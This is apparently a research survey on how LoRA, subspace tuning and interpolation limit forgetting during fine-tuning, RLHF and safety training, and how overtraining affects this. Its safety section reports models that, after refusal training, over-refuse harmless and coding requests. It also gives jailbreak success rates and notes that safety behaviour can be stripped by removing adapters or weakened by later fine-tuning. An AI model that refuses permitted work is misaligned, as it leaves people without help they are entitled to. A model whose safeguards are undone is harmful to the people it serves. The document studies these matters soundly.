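| Subspace tuning, refreshed every 10 steps | 79.5 | 74.9 |

Subspace tuning learned as much as full fine-tuning and prevented almost all of the forgetting. It also reduced KL divergence from the starting model on encyclopedia text by a factor of two to four. The lower divergence fits the output-shift explanation but does not test it, because a change in predictions on general text is close to being a measure of forgetting.

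This comparison probably makes full fine-tuning look worse than it could. Every method except OPLoRA used the same learning rate, and in a separate test on financial questions, full fine-tuning achieved its best target scores at a lower rate. The benefit of subspace tuning was also smaller on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. After training on tool use, that model lost 11.3 points on other tasks with full fine-tuning and 5.6 with subspace tuning. After training on science, it lost 5.5 and 5.7 points, respectively.

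A small experiment on Qwen2.5-0.5B suggests that step size affects forgetting even when updates avoid the protected directions. Chavan and colleagues taught the model eight short facts using two methods that kept the whole update out of those directions. Removing the protected part from the optimizer's final step raised the loss on unrelated sentences by only 0.13. Removing it from the gradient first, and again from the total change, raised the loss by 3.28. They attribute the difference to badly scaled steps, since the optimizer, Adam, adjusts its steps to the size of recent gradients.

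Without a refresh, subspace tuning is itself low-rank, although it is described as an alternative to low-rank methods. In a 4096 × 4096 matrix, protecting 99% of the directions leaves 41 free on each side, so the total update cannot exceed rank 41, which is within the usual range for LoRA. Unlike subspace tuning, LoRA can place its update in any direction, including the strongest ones.

The OPLoRA results are the best evidence that this placement matters. Protecting 99% of the directions instead of 128 or fewer preserved 10 more points on other tasks, with the same target score. Low rank alone therefore seems to be a crude substitute for choosing safe directions. But Chavan and colleagues did not include plain LoRA in this comparison, and protecting more directions also lowers the update's maximum rank. Training in 41 randomly chosen directions, instead of the 41 weakest, would separate the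 effect of placement from the effect of rank.

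## LoRA in instruction tuning, RLHF and safety training

Most of the evidence on LoRA and forgetting comes from training on code, mathematics or new facts. Alignment training mainly changes how a model behaves, such as whether it answers helpfully or refuses a dangerous request. Changing behavior may require a much smaller update than teaching a new skill. If so, any protection LoRA offers against forgetting would come with little loss of learning.

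### What instruction tuning changes

Ghosh, Evuru and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning*, argue that LoRA mostly teaches a model how to begin its answers, while full fine-tuning also alters what it knows. They trained several base models, mainly from the Llama-2 family, on sets of 1,000 to 326,000 instructions, with LoRA at rank 8. They then compared each fine-tuned model with its base model:

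1. Give the fine-tuned model an instruction and record its answer.
2. At each position in the answer, show the base model the instruction and the answer so far.
3. Find where the fine-tuned model's next token ranks among the base model's predictions. Rank 1 counts as unshifted, ranks 2 and 3 as marginal, and anything lower as shifted.
4. Calculate the KL divergence between the two models' predictions at that position.

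A fine-tuned model might answer a question about Saturn's moons with "Certainly! The largest is Titan." The base model might rank "Certainly" fiftieth as an opening, so that token is shifted. After "The largest is," the base model would probably rank "Titan" first, so that token is unshifted.

LoRA models had few shifted tokens, and adding training data barely changed the number. Their KL divergence was highest in the first 5% of each sentence and then dropped sharply. Full fine-tuning produced much larger shifts, spread more evenly through the sentence. When fully fine-tuned models made factual errors, the wrong words often came from training examples on similar subjects.

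The method can miss errors because the base model predicts each token from an answer that the fine-tuned model has already begun. If the answer opens with a false claim, the base model may continue the error, and the rest of it will count as unshifted. The analysis also cannot distinguish a change in wording from a change in knowledge. Ghosh and colleagues therefore had GPT-4 and human experts judge the answers as well. LoRA models trained on 1,000 examples scored higher for factual accuracy and usefulness than fully fine-tuned models trained on 326,000.

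That comparison varies the amount of training as well as the method. With three epochs and batches of 32, the LoRA run took about 94 steps and the full fine-tuning run about 30,600. Ghosh and colleagues also used the same learning rate, 5 × 10⁻⁵, for both methods, although LoRA usually needs a much higher rate. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2026) concluded from more than 3,000 experiments that LoRA is more sensitive to the learning rate than to other settings. An undertrained LoRA model would also stay close to its base model and gain little from extra data.

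After tuning learning rates, Thinking Machines got nearly the same loss from high-rank LoRA as from full fine-tuning. Biderman and colleagues got similar chat scores from the two methods, so LoRA can probably learn more than how to open a response. The results from Ghosh and colleagues are better evidence that a competent chat model needs only a small shift from the base model than that LoRA cannot produce a large one. Ghosh and colleagues also found that models trained with RLHF resembled their LoRA models more than their fully fine-tuned ones, so preference training may also need only a small shift.

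### LoRA with PPO

Sun, Gupta and Iyyer (2023), in *Exploring the impact of low-rank adaptation on the performance, efficiency, and regularization of RLHF*, tested LoRA in the reinforcement learning stage of RLHF. They started from a supervised fine-tuned LLaMA 7B released by AlpacaFarm, a public toolkit for RLHF research, and ran PPO with rank-8 LoRA on only the attention blocks. They compared the result with AlpacaFarm's own fully fine-tuned PPO model.

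The win rates below are against text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, on 805 instructions. Language models judged the responses. To measure factual accuracy, the team asked each model for biographies of 183 people, split the text into single claims and calculated the share that were true. The last two columns are estimates, calculated by multiplying this share by the average number of claims.

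| Model | Win rate | Factual accuracy | Claims per biography | True claims | False claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised model, before PPO | 37.0% | 39.7% | 19.3 | 7.7 | 11.6 |
| PPO, full fine-tuning, KL penalty | 46.7% | 34.5% | 37.1 | 12.8 | 24.3 |
| PPO, LoRA, KL penalty | 47.5% | 39.4% | 26.7 | 10.5 | 16.2 |
| PPO, LoRA, no penalty | 48.2% | 38.4% | 33.9 | 13.0 | 20.9 |

Full fine-tuning lowered factual accuracy by 5.2 points, while LoRA with the same penalty lowered it by 0.3 and had a slightly higher win rate. Some of the accuracy difference may come from length, since a model that writes more has to go beyond the best-known facts. The LoRA model without a penalty is a fairer comparison because its biographies were almost as long as those of the fully fine-tuned model. It made about as many true claims and three or four fewer false ones, so length is unlikely to explain the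 whole difference.

The main weakness is that Sun and colleagues lacked the hardware to run full fine-tuning themselves. AlpacaFarm's model is a single checkpoint, which its developers selected by win rate after the equivalent of 40 steps in the LoRA setup. The LoRA models trained for 100 steps, and their results are averages over three runs. The difference in factual accuracy could therefore come from something other than LoRA.

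Sun and colleagues also suggest that LoRA might replace the KL penalty, because removing the penalty did not lower the win rate. But low rank alone limited drift much less than the penalty did. By step 180, the model without a penalty had six times the KL divergence of the model with a standard one. Its win rate was still 47% to 49%, above that of AlpacaFarm's PPO model, so the extra drift did little harm in this case. Across their runs, win rates were highest at a divergence of about 0.05 to 0.12 per token and dropped significantly at higher levels. Sun and colleagues did not run full fine-tuning without a penalty, so it is unclear whether LoRA made the penalty unnecessary.

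Lowering α, the setting that scales LoRA's update, from 64 to 1 at the same rank cut the win rate by about 6 points. Rottman, Tonin and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting Low-Rank Adapters and Policy Stability in GRPO Fine-Tuning*, report that LoRA without a KL penalty preserved accuracy in short GRPO runs on models of 1 to 3 billion parameters. They also found that drift increased with rank, and they describe their experiments as exploratory. A developer could reasonably drop the penalty in a short run at low rank to save the compute used by the reference model, but would still need to monitor the drift.

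### How much a reward can teach

Thinking Machines compared LoRA, at ranks as low as 1, with full fine-tuning in reinforcement learning. They trained the base model Llama-3.1-8B on mathematics problems, rewarded correct final answers and searched for the best learning rate for each method. Rank-1 LoRA reached the same peak accuracy as full fine-tuning. In a larger experiment with Qwen3-8B on harder problems, training progressed almost identically at every rank, and the models learned to backtrack and check their work under both methods.

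They had expected this result because a reward carries so little information. In supervised training, every token of the example answer can teach the model something. In reinforcement learning, an attempt that may contain thousands of tokens earns a single reward for being right or wrong, which conveys at most one bit. Their run used about 10,000 problems with 32 attempts at each:

10,000 × 32 × 1 bit = 320,000 bits.

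Rank-1 LoRA on this model has about 3 million parameters, nearly ten times the number of bits. The actual information is even lower, because a predictable reward conveys less. If the model is right 90% of the time, each attempt conveys only 0.47 bits on average.

The calculation shows that rank 1 has enough capacity, but not that training will succeed. *Structure Over Scale* (2026) reports GRPO runs in which performance collapsed abruptly once the LoRA rank was high enough. Runs with a constant learning rate also collapsed at a batch size of 64, although Thinking Machines had found constant learning rates stable. The paper attributes the disagreement to a combination of batch size, training length and learning-rate schedule rather than to any particular rank.

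mlsquare's *Reproducing LoRA without Regret*, a small replication on Qwen3-4B, also found that LoRA could match full fine-tuning in both supervised and reinforcement learning when data was limited. *Tina* used LoRA during reinforcement learning to improve a 1.5-billion-parameter model's reasoning performance by more than 20%, making it competitive with other models trained by reinforcement learning from the same base.

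These results concern how well LoRA learns, and methods that learn equally well may forget different amounts. Reinforcement learning may cause little forgetting for LoRA to prevent. Shenfeld and colleagues found that it caused less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning. In preliminary GRPO experiments on legal data, Thede and colleagues found an average loss of about 4% across groups of capabilities, similar to the loss from DPO. LoRA would have to reduce this already modest loss to count as a remedy.

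### Teaching refusals to reasoning models

Safety training can cause much larger losses. Models that learn to reason at length often become less safe, and supervised training on refusals can then damage their reasoning, an effect earlier researchers named the "safety tax." *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (Xue and Mirzasoleiman, 2025) tests whether LoRA avoids this damage.

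The experiments used two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and its 14-billion-parameter counterpart, fine-tuned on harmful requests paired with refusals. Full fine-tuning ran for five epochs, while LoRA ran for ten at rank 1 and was applied only to the feed-forward blocks. The safety score was the share of the models' answers to 310 harmful requests that were classified as safe by another model, Llama Guard. The reasoning tests covered competition mathematics (AIME 2024), graduate-level science (GPQA) and code (HumanEval and MBPP).

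In Xue and Mirzasoleiman's experiments, full fine-tuning made both the 7-billion-parameter and 14-billion-parameter models safe but clearly lowered their reasoning scores. At 7 billion parameters, the best LoRA checkpoints beat the starting model on every reasoning test and scored about 0.03 lower on safety than full fine-tuning, on a scale from 0 to 1. At 14 billion, the LoRA model was about as safe as the fully fine-tuned one and lost a little reasoning ability. Xue and Mirzasoleiman plot most of their scores without giving exact values.

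In the larger model, reasoning generally declined as rank increased, though only slightly between ranks 1 and 8, and safety declined between ranks 4 and 64. However, full fine-tuning was safer than rank 64. Restricting LoRA to the up projection, one of the three matrices in each feed-forward block, gave an even better trade-off. Updating that matrix in just 16 of the 48 layers was often enough if those layers were in the middle.

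The comparison probably favors LoRA. Both methods used a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵, so full fine-tuning may have changed the model more than necessary. Choosing the best of ten LoRA checkpoints by their scores on the test questions also inflates LoRA's results slightly, especially on AIME, which has only 30 problems.

Some of the apparent loss of reasoning was excessive refusal caused by training. Xue and Mirzasoleiman note that the fully fine-tuned model often refused to answer coding questions. The model could still program, since it scored highly in an earlier evaluation that supplied the opening words of each answer, which pushed it into writing code.

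### Refusal training in numbers

In *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) report exact scores from a similar experiment on three ordinary assistants. They trained each on 4,000 jailbreak prompts (requests worded to get around a model's safeguards) paired with safe answers. In one version of full fine-tuning, they added 12,000 general instructions to protect the assistants' other abilities. The first column below shows how often jailbreaks from a separate test, WildJailbreak, succeeded, so lower is better.

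| Model and training | Jailbreak success | MT-Bench (out of 10) | MMLU | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen2.5-7B**, starting model | 40.1% | 7.65 | 70.4% | 71.2% |
| Full fine-tuning, safety data only | 0.1% | 6.64 | 67.2% | 60.4% |
| Full fine-tuning, mixed data | 16.3% | 6.80 | 68.8% | 61.4% |
| LoRA, safety data only | 7.8% | 7.64 | 69.5% | 70.2% |
| **Llama-3.1-8B**, starting model | 18.3% | 7.43 | 54.5% | 45.8% |
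| Full fine-tuning, safety data only | 0.1% | 6.06 | 9.3% | 32.6% |
| Full fine-tuning, mixed data | 15.3% | 7.10 | 63.4% | 42.0% |
| LoRA, safety data only | 0.5% | 7.31 | 53.5% | 45.6% |
| **Mistral-7B**, starting model | 56.7% | 6.55 | 56.8% | 10.0% |
| Full fine-tuning, safety data only | 0.0% | 3.08 | 6.3% | 0.4% |
| Full fine-tuning, mixed data | 29.4% | 5.83 | 55.5% | 14.4% |
| LoRA, safety data only | 7.2% | 6.20 | 53.4% | 12.6% |

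With LoRA, the models were slightly less safe than with full fine-tuning on the same data, but they kept far more of their other abilities. Compared with full fine-tuning on mixed data, LoRA blocked more jailbreaks and scored higher on MT-Bench for all three models, but it scored lower on MMLU for Llama and Mistral.

The two lowest MMLU scores after full fine-tuning, 9.3% and 6.3%, are far below the 25% or so expected from guessing among four options, so forgetting facts cannot be the only cause. The models must have been failing to give valid answers, and when Mou and colleagues read the outputs, they found frequent refusals of harmless requests. Here LoRA helped mainly by stopping refusals from spreading to ordinary questions.

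LoRA's results were weaker with DPO. On Qwen, it reduced jailbreak success only to 29.4%, while full fine-tuning on the same safety data reduced it to 16.0%. LoRA did preserve mathematics better (71.6% against 66.4%). Its advantage in refusal training therefore does not necessarily carry over to other ways of teaching the same behavior.

Mou and colleagues also added new jailbreak types in three rounds, as a developer might after each round of testing. After the third round, LoRA refusal training had cut Llama's jailbreak success rate to 1.5%, with an MMLU score of 53.7%. Full fine-tuning with DPO left the jailbreak success rate at 8.7% and the MMLU score at 44.7%. The two runs differ in training objective as well as update method, so either or both could explain the gap.

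### Why a narrow target might suit LoRA

Xue and Mirzasoleiman support their results with a theory about linear models. The starting model performs an old task perfectly, and the new task depends on entirely different input directions. The spread of each task's weights is its intrinsic dimension, the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest one squared. If C is the loss from always predicting zero, LoRA at rank r satisfies

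new-task loss ≥ C × (1 − r / intrinsic dimension of new task)

old-task loss ≤ C × (excess rank / intrinsic dimension of old task) + a small error.

The excess rank is r minus the rank that the new task needs. The second bound also requires r to be at least that needed rank and the new task's signal to be strong enough. LoRA should therefore work best when the new task is narrow and the old one is broad. With an excess rank of 3, an old task of intrinsic dimension 118.5 would lose at most about 2.5% of C, while one of dimension 15.5 could lose 19%. Refusing is plausibly a narrow task and reasoning plausibly a broad one, which would explain the success at rank 1.

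In the same theory, full fine-tuning always destroys the old task, but only because training runs until the new-task loss reaches its minimum. The old weights respond to small noise in the new data, so removing them lowers the new-task loss very slightly. If that noise is a tenth as large as the new task's signal, gradient descent removes the old weights 100 times more slowly than it learns the new ones. By the time it has learned 99% of the new weights, it has removed less than 5% of the old ones. The theory therefore supports stopping full fine-tuning early as well as using LoRA.

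In one experiment, on Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, an assistant without special reasoning training, LoRA no longer gave a good trade-off between safety and instruction following. This fits the theory's prediction for cases where the old task is simpler. Xue and Mirzasoleiman suggest that instruction following has a lower intrinsic dimension than reasoning, but they did not measure it. Mou and colleagues' success with three larger assistants makes this explanation less convincing.

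### Robustness of behavior trained with LoRA

A small update might be easier to undo than one that changes every weight. If a developer distributes LoRA's matrices as a separate file, anyone who controls the model can leave them out and recover the starting model exactly. Merging the update into the weights prevents this, but the trained behavior may still not survive hostile prompts or further training.

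Jailbreak prompts succeeded more often against models trained with LoRA than against models fully fine-tuned on the same data, by 7.8 percentage points for Qwen and 0.4 for Llama. These differences do not measure robustness alone, because a model that refuses almost everything is also hard to jailbreak.

Further training can weaken safety. *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* (2025) describes earlier findings that even LoRA fine-tuning for an ordinary purpose can increase unsafe answers. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) argues that LoRA usually keeps a model's outputs close to those of its starting model, and reports that supervised training without LoRA at a high learning rate harmed safety and general ability. Adding new answers to 5% of the original safety prompts helped preserve safety during later training on mathematics.

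*SPQR* (2025) similarly found that later LoRA training of image generators generally harmed safety less than broader fine-tuning did, and that the harm grew as the rank rose from 4 to 16. Safety measures that erased specific concepts or steered the prompt were more vulnerable than others. However, these studies vary the later training and do not compare refusals learned through LoRA with refusals learned through full fine-tuning.

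Full fine-tuning may not make refusals more robust. Xue and Mirzasoleiman cite earlier work in which a single direction in a model's internal activity could control refusal, so an update can change every weight and still leave refusal dependent on one direction. But full fine-tuning may also create several separate mechanisms for refusal, some of which could survive when later training damages the others. To decide between these possibilities, researchers would need two models that refuse the same harmful requests and answer the same harmless ones before the later training begins. Mou and colleagues' models do not meet this condition because the fully fine-tuned ones refuse too much.

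### Capacity at each stage

Refusal training needs the least capacity. It uses supervised data, which normally contains far more information than rewards, but refusals are repetitive. Every answer in Xue and Mirzasoleiman's dataset begins with the same short thought and then declines, so the model mainly has to learn when to refuse.

RLHF also seems to need little LoRA capacity. Rank 8 was enough for Sun and colleagues, whose reward model was trained on 10,000 human comparisons, each carrying at most one bit of information about which answer a person preferred. However, Lin and colleagues needed a much higher rank when they left out the attention blocks.

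LoRA's results vary more in instruction tuning because the data can teach skills as well as style. Thinking Machines found that low ranks fell behind in long supervised runs, but that rank 1 was enough for mathematical reasoning in reinforcement learning. The capacity needed therefore depends on the training signal as well as the skill.

*SRPO* (2026) used a signal between these extremes, in which the model generates its own answers and receives feedback on every token. LoRA at rank 128 scored about 71.7% on AIME 2024, or 97.8% of full fine-tuning's 73.3%. The paper suggests that detailed feedback suits low-rank updates because it makes each example more informative. Thinking Machines' argument implies the opposite, since more information takes more capacity to store. However, rank 128 may have had enough capacity for the result to be consistent with either explanation.

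## Heavily pretrained models

Developers now often pretrain models far beyond the compute-optimal ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter. Llama-2-7B was pretrained at about 13 times that ratio, and Llama-3-8B, with 15 trillion tokens, at over 90 times. Longer pretraining makes a small model more capable without making it more expensive to run. But Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* that it can also make a model forget more during fine-tuning, eventually enough to outweigh the benefit of the extra pretraining. They call this catastrophic overtraining. Remedies for forgetting may therefore matter most for overtrained models, but this finding doesn't show that interpolation or LoRA works especially well on them.

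### A better base model with worse results

Springer and colleagues took six checkpoints of OLMo-1B, an open model with about 1 billion parameters, saved from 41 billion to 3.1 trillion tokens into pretraining. They instruction-tuned each one on Anthropic-HH, a collection of about 180,000 human preference comparisons, using only the preferred answers. For each checkpoint, they tried seven learning rates, kept the one that gave the best AlpacaEval score, and averaged three fine-tuning runs.

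The base model kept improving throughout pretraining, but after instruction tuning, the 3-trillion-token model did up to 3% worse on AlpacaEval and about 2% worse on ARC than the 2.3-trillion-token one. Overall, it fell back to the level of the 1.5-trillion-token checkpoint, losing the benefit of half its pretraining. When the models were instead trained to answer questions about images, longer pretraining improved that skill, but some language scores still fell.

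These differences are small, and all six checkpoints come from one pretraining run. The team saw no such decline in OLMo-2-7B up to 3 trillion tokens, but that is only about 430 tokens per parameter, and the decline in OLMo-1B began at about 2,500. If the decline depends on this ratio, a 7-billion-parameter model would reach the same point at about 17.5 trillion tokens.

### Progressive sensitivity

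Springer and colleagues studied the cause by pretraining their own models, with 15 to 90 million parameters, on 4 to 128 billion tokens of web text. In the longest run, the 30-million-parameter model was trained on over 4,000 tokens per parameter, more than OLMo-1B was. They then added the same amount of Gaussian noise to the weights at every pretraining length and measured the rise in perplexity on held-out web text.

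The same noise did more damage after longer pretraining, a pattern called progressive sensitivity. As pretraining continued, perplexity after the noise first fell, because the base model improved faster than the damage grew, and then rose once the damage grew faster. With more noise, perplexity started rising earlier in pretraining.

Their theory of a simple linear network shows how this can happen. The network learns features one at a time, from strongest to weakest. In the idealized case, learning a feature of strength σ changes the loss after noise by

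2dγ²σ − σ²,

where d is the size of the network's layers and γ is the standard deviation of the noise. The second term is the error that the feature removes, and the first is the extra damage that noise can now do. If 2dγ² = 3, learning a feature of strength 10 lowers the loss by 70 and one of strength 5 lowers it by 10, but one of strength 2 raises it by 2. Late in pretraining, the remaining features are too weak to make up for the sensitivity they add.

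Fine-tuning gave the same pattern as noise. At a fixed learning rate, the weights moved about the same distance whatever the length of pretraining, but perplexity on web text rose more in models with longer pretraining. Even with the best learning rate for each model, very long pretraining led to worse perplexity on web text after fine-tuning on four of six target tasks, and to worse results on the target task itself for two of the six.

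*Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (Watts, Li and colleagues, 2026) confirmed the increase in sensitivity in models with up to 150 million parameters, trained on up to 192 billion tokens. It is not an independent replication, because several of the same researchers worked on it. But it compares models at equal fine-tuning loss, which rules out the possibility that the overtrained models forgot more only because they had learned more during fine-tuning.

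### What a smaller weight change would save

Watts and colleagues approximate the damage from a small weight change as

damage = ½ × sensitivity × distance².

Sensitivity here is the curvature of the pretraining loss in the direction of the weight change. As in the earlier quadratic example, interpolating at λ = 0.5 halves the distance from the pretrained weights and so removes three quarters of the damage, whatever the sensitivity.

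The invented losses below compare two checkpoints of one model, with the later checkpoint three times as sensitive. Lower is better.

| | Earlier checkpoint | Later checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Loss before fine-tuning | 10.00 | 9.00 |
| Damage from full fine-tuning | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| Loss after full fine-tuning | 11.00 | 12.00 |
| Damage at λ = 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Loss at λ = 0.5 | 10.25 | 9.75 |
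| Damage avoided | 0.75 | 2.25 |

Interpolation avoids 75% of the damage in both cases, but the absolute reduction is three times as large for the later checkpoint. It also makes the later checkpoint better than the earlier one again. This is an inference from the formula, not an experimental result.

The same reasoning applies to any method that shortens the weight change. Springer and colleagues found that the distance the weights moved was roughly proportional to the fine-tuning learning rate, so halving the rate should also remove about three quarters of the damage. LoRA does not directly limit this distance, so the formula predicts a benefit only if LoRA's update is shorter than that of full fine-tuning or moves the weights in a direction to which the old abilities are less sensitive.

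The formula is also approximate for large changes, and the evidence conflicts on which way it errs. Springer and colleagues took three 30-million-parameter models, pretrained on 32, 64 and 128 billion tokens, and moved each one step by step toward a version fine-tuned to classify news articles. The formula worked for small steps but greatly underestimated the loss for large ones. In that case, interpolation would prevent more damage than the formula suggests. If damage grew with the cube of the distance, for example, halving the distance would remove seven eighths of it.

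Watts and colleagues found the opposite after fine-tuning 60-million-parameter models on code. The formula usually overestimated the damage, and the error was larger after longer pretraining. Halving the distance might then remove less than three quarters of the damage, and the proportional reduction might be smaller for overtrained models. The two experiments used different models and fine-tuning data, so it remains a rough starting point to assume that the proportional reduction is the same regardless of pretraining length.

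### The cost of holding the model back

A model that changes less during fine-tuning usually learns less of the new task. Springer and colleagues proved a version of this trade-off for their linear network. If the new task is different enough and fine-tuning is unconstrained, longer pretraining eventually makes the final model worse on the old task. A penalty for moving away from the starting model allows more pretraining before this happens, but the model then learns less of the new task.

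Their proof also says something about interpolation. With a penalty of strength s, each learned feature ends up close to

(value for the new task + s × pretrained value) / (1 + s).

This is an interpolation with λ = 1/(1 + s), applied to the network's overall input-output map instead of its individual weights. Suppose pretraining gives a feature the value 1, while the new task needs 3. If error is the squared distance from the ideal value, the results are:

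| λ | Final value | Old-task error | New-task error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0 | 4 |
| 0.25 | 1.5 | 0.25 | 2.25 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 3.0 | 4 | 0 |

If pretraining had stopped before the network learned this feature, the feature's value would have stayed at 0 and the old-task error would be 1. Learning the feature therefore helps the old task only if λ is below 0.5. Interpolation with such a λ can preserve the benefit of longer pretraining here, but the model then misses more than a quarter of what it could learn about the new task.

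Experiments with language models suggest that the trade-off between learning and forgetting can be milder in practice. In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) fine-tuned four models of about 1 billion parameters each at a range of learning rates. Among runs with the same loss on the instruction data, those with lower learning rates had forgotten less. However, they measured loss on the training examples, so the models may not have been equally good at following new instructions.

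*Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) tests two remedies on OLMo-1B checkpoints from several points in pretraining: replay, which includes a fixed share of pretraining text, and loss smoothing, which shifts gradually from the pretraining loss to the instruction-tuning loss. Both reduced the harm from overtraining and maintained strong performance on the target task, but both need pretraining data. Interpolation doesn't, and it mostly beat replay in Lin and colleagues' RLHF experiments, so it would be a natural addition to this comparison.

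### Learning-rate decay

OLMo-1B's developers lowered the learning rate during pretraining, so its later public checkpoints differ from earlier ones in learning rate as well as token count. Springer and colleagues acknowledge this confound, which matters because a lower learning rate allows the weights to settle where the loss is more sharply curved.

A one-weight example shows why. If the loss is ½hx², where h is the curvature, a step of gradient descent with learning rate η changes x to (1 − ηh)x. When h is greater than 2/η, each step overshoots by more than the last, so training cannot stay near the minimum. Halving the learning rate doubles this limit on the curvature. Language models are trained with more complicated optimizers, so the exact limit may not apply to them.

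Rofin and colleagues examined two models, Apertus 8B and SmolLM3-3B, whose developers kept the learning rate constant for most of pretraining and lowered it only at the end. Sensitivity to noise stayed flat during the constant phase, then rose sharply when the rate began to fall, as did forgetting after fine-tuning SmolLM3. The researchers conclude that learning-rate decay, not token count alone, drives overtraining, but say they can't strictly claim causality.

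Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence in *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*. They pretrained otherwise identical models with and without decay and searched for the best fine-tuning learning rate for each. The table shows the average score without decay minus the best average score with decay, in points.

| Model | Before instruction tuning | After instruction tuning |
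|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | −1.7 | +0.3 |
| 8 billion parameters | −0.8 | +1.1 |
| 1 billion parameters, 2 trillion tokens | −1.5 | +0.7 |
| Same, plus 500 billion tokens of higher-quality data | −0.3 | +1.4 |

Models trained without decay were worse before instruction tuning but slightly better after it. In the first 1-billion-parameter experiment, decay also made the loss two to three times as sharply curved. The average scores combine newly learned skills with older ones, so they do not measure forgetting separately.

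Learning-rate decay can also be shortened rather than skipped. Watts and colleagues varied its length in 60-million-parameter models trained on 192 billion tokens. Decay over the last 20% of training gave the best base model, but the shortest decay they tried, 5%, gave the best trade-off between learning and forgetting.

They had even more success with sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), an optimizer that steers training toward weights whose near neighbors also have low loss. They used it to train OLMo-2-1B, already pretrained on 4 trillion tokens, for another 50 billion. At equal fine-tuning loss, this reduced forgetting by 31% after mathematics training and 35% after general instruction tuning, but did not help after training on music data. In smaller models, SAM also improved results when they penalized weight changes during fine-tuning. Pretraining with SAM can therefore complement limits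 on weight changes, but only for those able to continue pretraining.

Learning rate decay may not fully explain the sensitivity of heavily pretrained models. In the controlled experiments by Springer and colleagues, every pretraining run ended with a learning rate of zero, yet longer runs still produced more sensitive models. But longer runs also spent more time at low rates. With their schedule, the rate is below a tenth of its peak for roughly the last fifth of training, which is less than 1 billion tokens in the shortest run and about 25 billion in the longest. The experiments therefore don't fully separate the effect of decay from that of token count.

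### Testing interpolation and LoRA directly

No published experiment appears to compare interpolation or LoRA with full fine-tuning, for both learning and forgetting, on checkpoints of one model at several token counts. Springer and colleagues list no LoRA runs and mention interpolation only as a possible remedy, although they did interpolate models with three pretraining lengths in their news classification test. In that test they measured only the pretraining loss, not how much of the new task each interpolated model had learned. Watts and colleagues leave adapters, the family of methods that includes LoRA, to future work.

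*Transformers Stop Thinking Too Early, and a Tiny LoRA Fixes It* (2026) comes closest to testing how the amount of pretraining affects LoRA. It applies the same LoRA training to OLMo-3-7B checkpoints taken after 21, 84 and 336 billion tokens, then measures how long a chain of linked lookups each can follow. The lengths were about 1.5, 10.2 and 23.7 lines, respectively, so LoRA brought out more ability in later checkpoints. But the experiment did not measure forgetting, and even the last checkpoint had seen only 48 tokens per parameter, far fewer than the overtrained OLMo-1B.

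Comparing separate studies cannot fill this gap. *Collaborative Parameter Learning* reports that LoRA gives no overall protection against forgetting at equal learning, but it tests only Qwen2.5-1.5B at its final token count. Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B differ in pretraining data and architecture as well as pretraining length, so any of these could explain why a remedy works better on one than the other.

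Merging may become harder after long pretraining. *The Butterfly Effect* (2025) examines how small disturbances early in fine-tuning can lead two copies of a model to solutions separated by a loss barrier. Longer pretraining made fine-tuning less stable in this way for some OLMo and BERT checkpoints. This finding is more relevant to methods that average several fine-tuned copies, such as Disperse-then-Merge, than to interpolation between a fine-tuned model and its own starting point.

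A direct test could work as follows:

1. Pretrain a 1-billion-parameter model at a constant learning rate and save checkpoints at, for example, 0.5, 1, 2 and 3 trillion tokens.
2. Train a copy of each checkpoint for another 50 billion tokens while lowering the learning rate to zero. Train a second copy for the same number of tokens without lowering it.
3. Instruction-tune all eight models with full fine-tuning at several learning rates, and with LoRA at several ranks and learning rates.
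4. Interpolate between each fully fine-tuned model and its starting model at several values of λ.
5. For each starting model, compare how much the three methods forget at the same score on new instructions.

Comparing the two copies of each checkpoint would show the effect of decay, and comparing copies with the same schedule would show the effect of token count. Researchers should report the reduction in forgetting both in points and as a share of the forgetting under full fine-tuning. The quadratic formula predicts that only the reduction in points will grow with sensitivity. If the share grew too, the remedy would help overtrained models more than their greater sensitivity alone would explain.

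The test is also worth repeating with RLHF. The language-model experiments on overtraining described here used supervised fine-tuning, and reinforcement learning often changes the weights much less. RLHF might therefore do little damage to an overtrained model, even without a remedy.

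## Model size

Remedies for forgetting may be most valuable for small models, which have less capacity to spare. Showing this requires separate evidence that small models lose more in alignment training and that interpolation or LoRA recovers more of what they lose. For example, suppose a small model loses 10 points and a large one loses 4. A remedy that restores 2 points to the small model and 3 to the large one helps the large model more, even though the small model lost more.

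### How much models of different sizes lose

The best-known evidence that small models lose more capability comes from Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). The team trained models of up to 52 billion parameters and tested them on seven benchmarks covering general knowledge, school science, common sense and story completion. Without worked examples in the prompt, RLHF lowered average accuracy in the small models but raised it in those with 13 and 52 billion parameters. With worked examples, the two largest models did about as well as before RLHF. The team's answer to whether RLHF harms the capabilities of large models was "an almost-categorical no".

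Programming followed the same pattern. Bai and colleagues took models already fine-tuned on Python code and gave them RLHF on ordinary conversations. HumanEval scores fell in the small models and rose in the large ones. The gains were modest, and a suitable prompt improved the original 52-billion-parameter code model slightly more than RLHF did. For large models, RLHF seems to have made existing skills easier to use without adding much to them.

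Two features of the experiment may exaggerate the difference between model sizes. The human feedback came from conversations with 52-billion-parameter models, so it suited the largest model best. The multiple-choice prompts also listed the options, a format that helped large models and hurt small ones. Bai and colleagues acknowledge both points.

Large models can also forget. Ouyang and colleagues' 175-billion-parameter model got much worse at SQuADv2 and translation after PPO. This is compatible with Bai and colleagues' results, because their seven benchmarks include neither translation nor a test like SQuADv2, and a large model can keep its general knowledge while getting worse at particular tasks.

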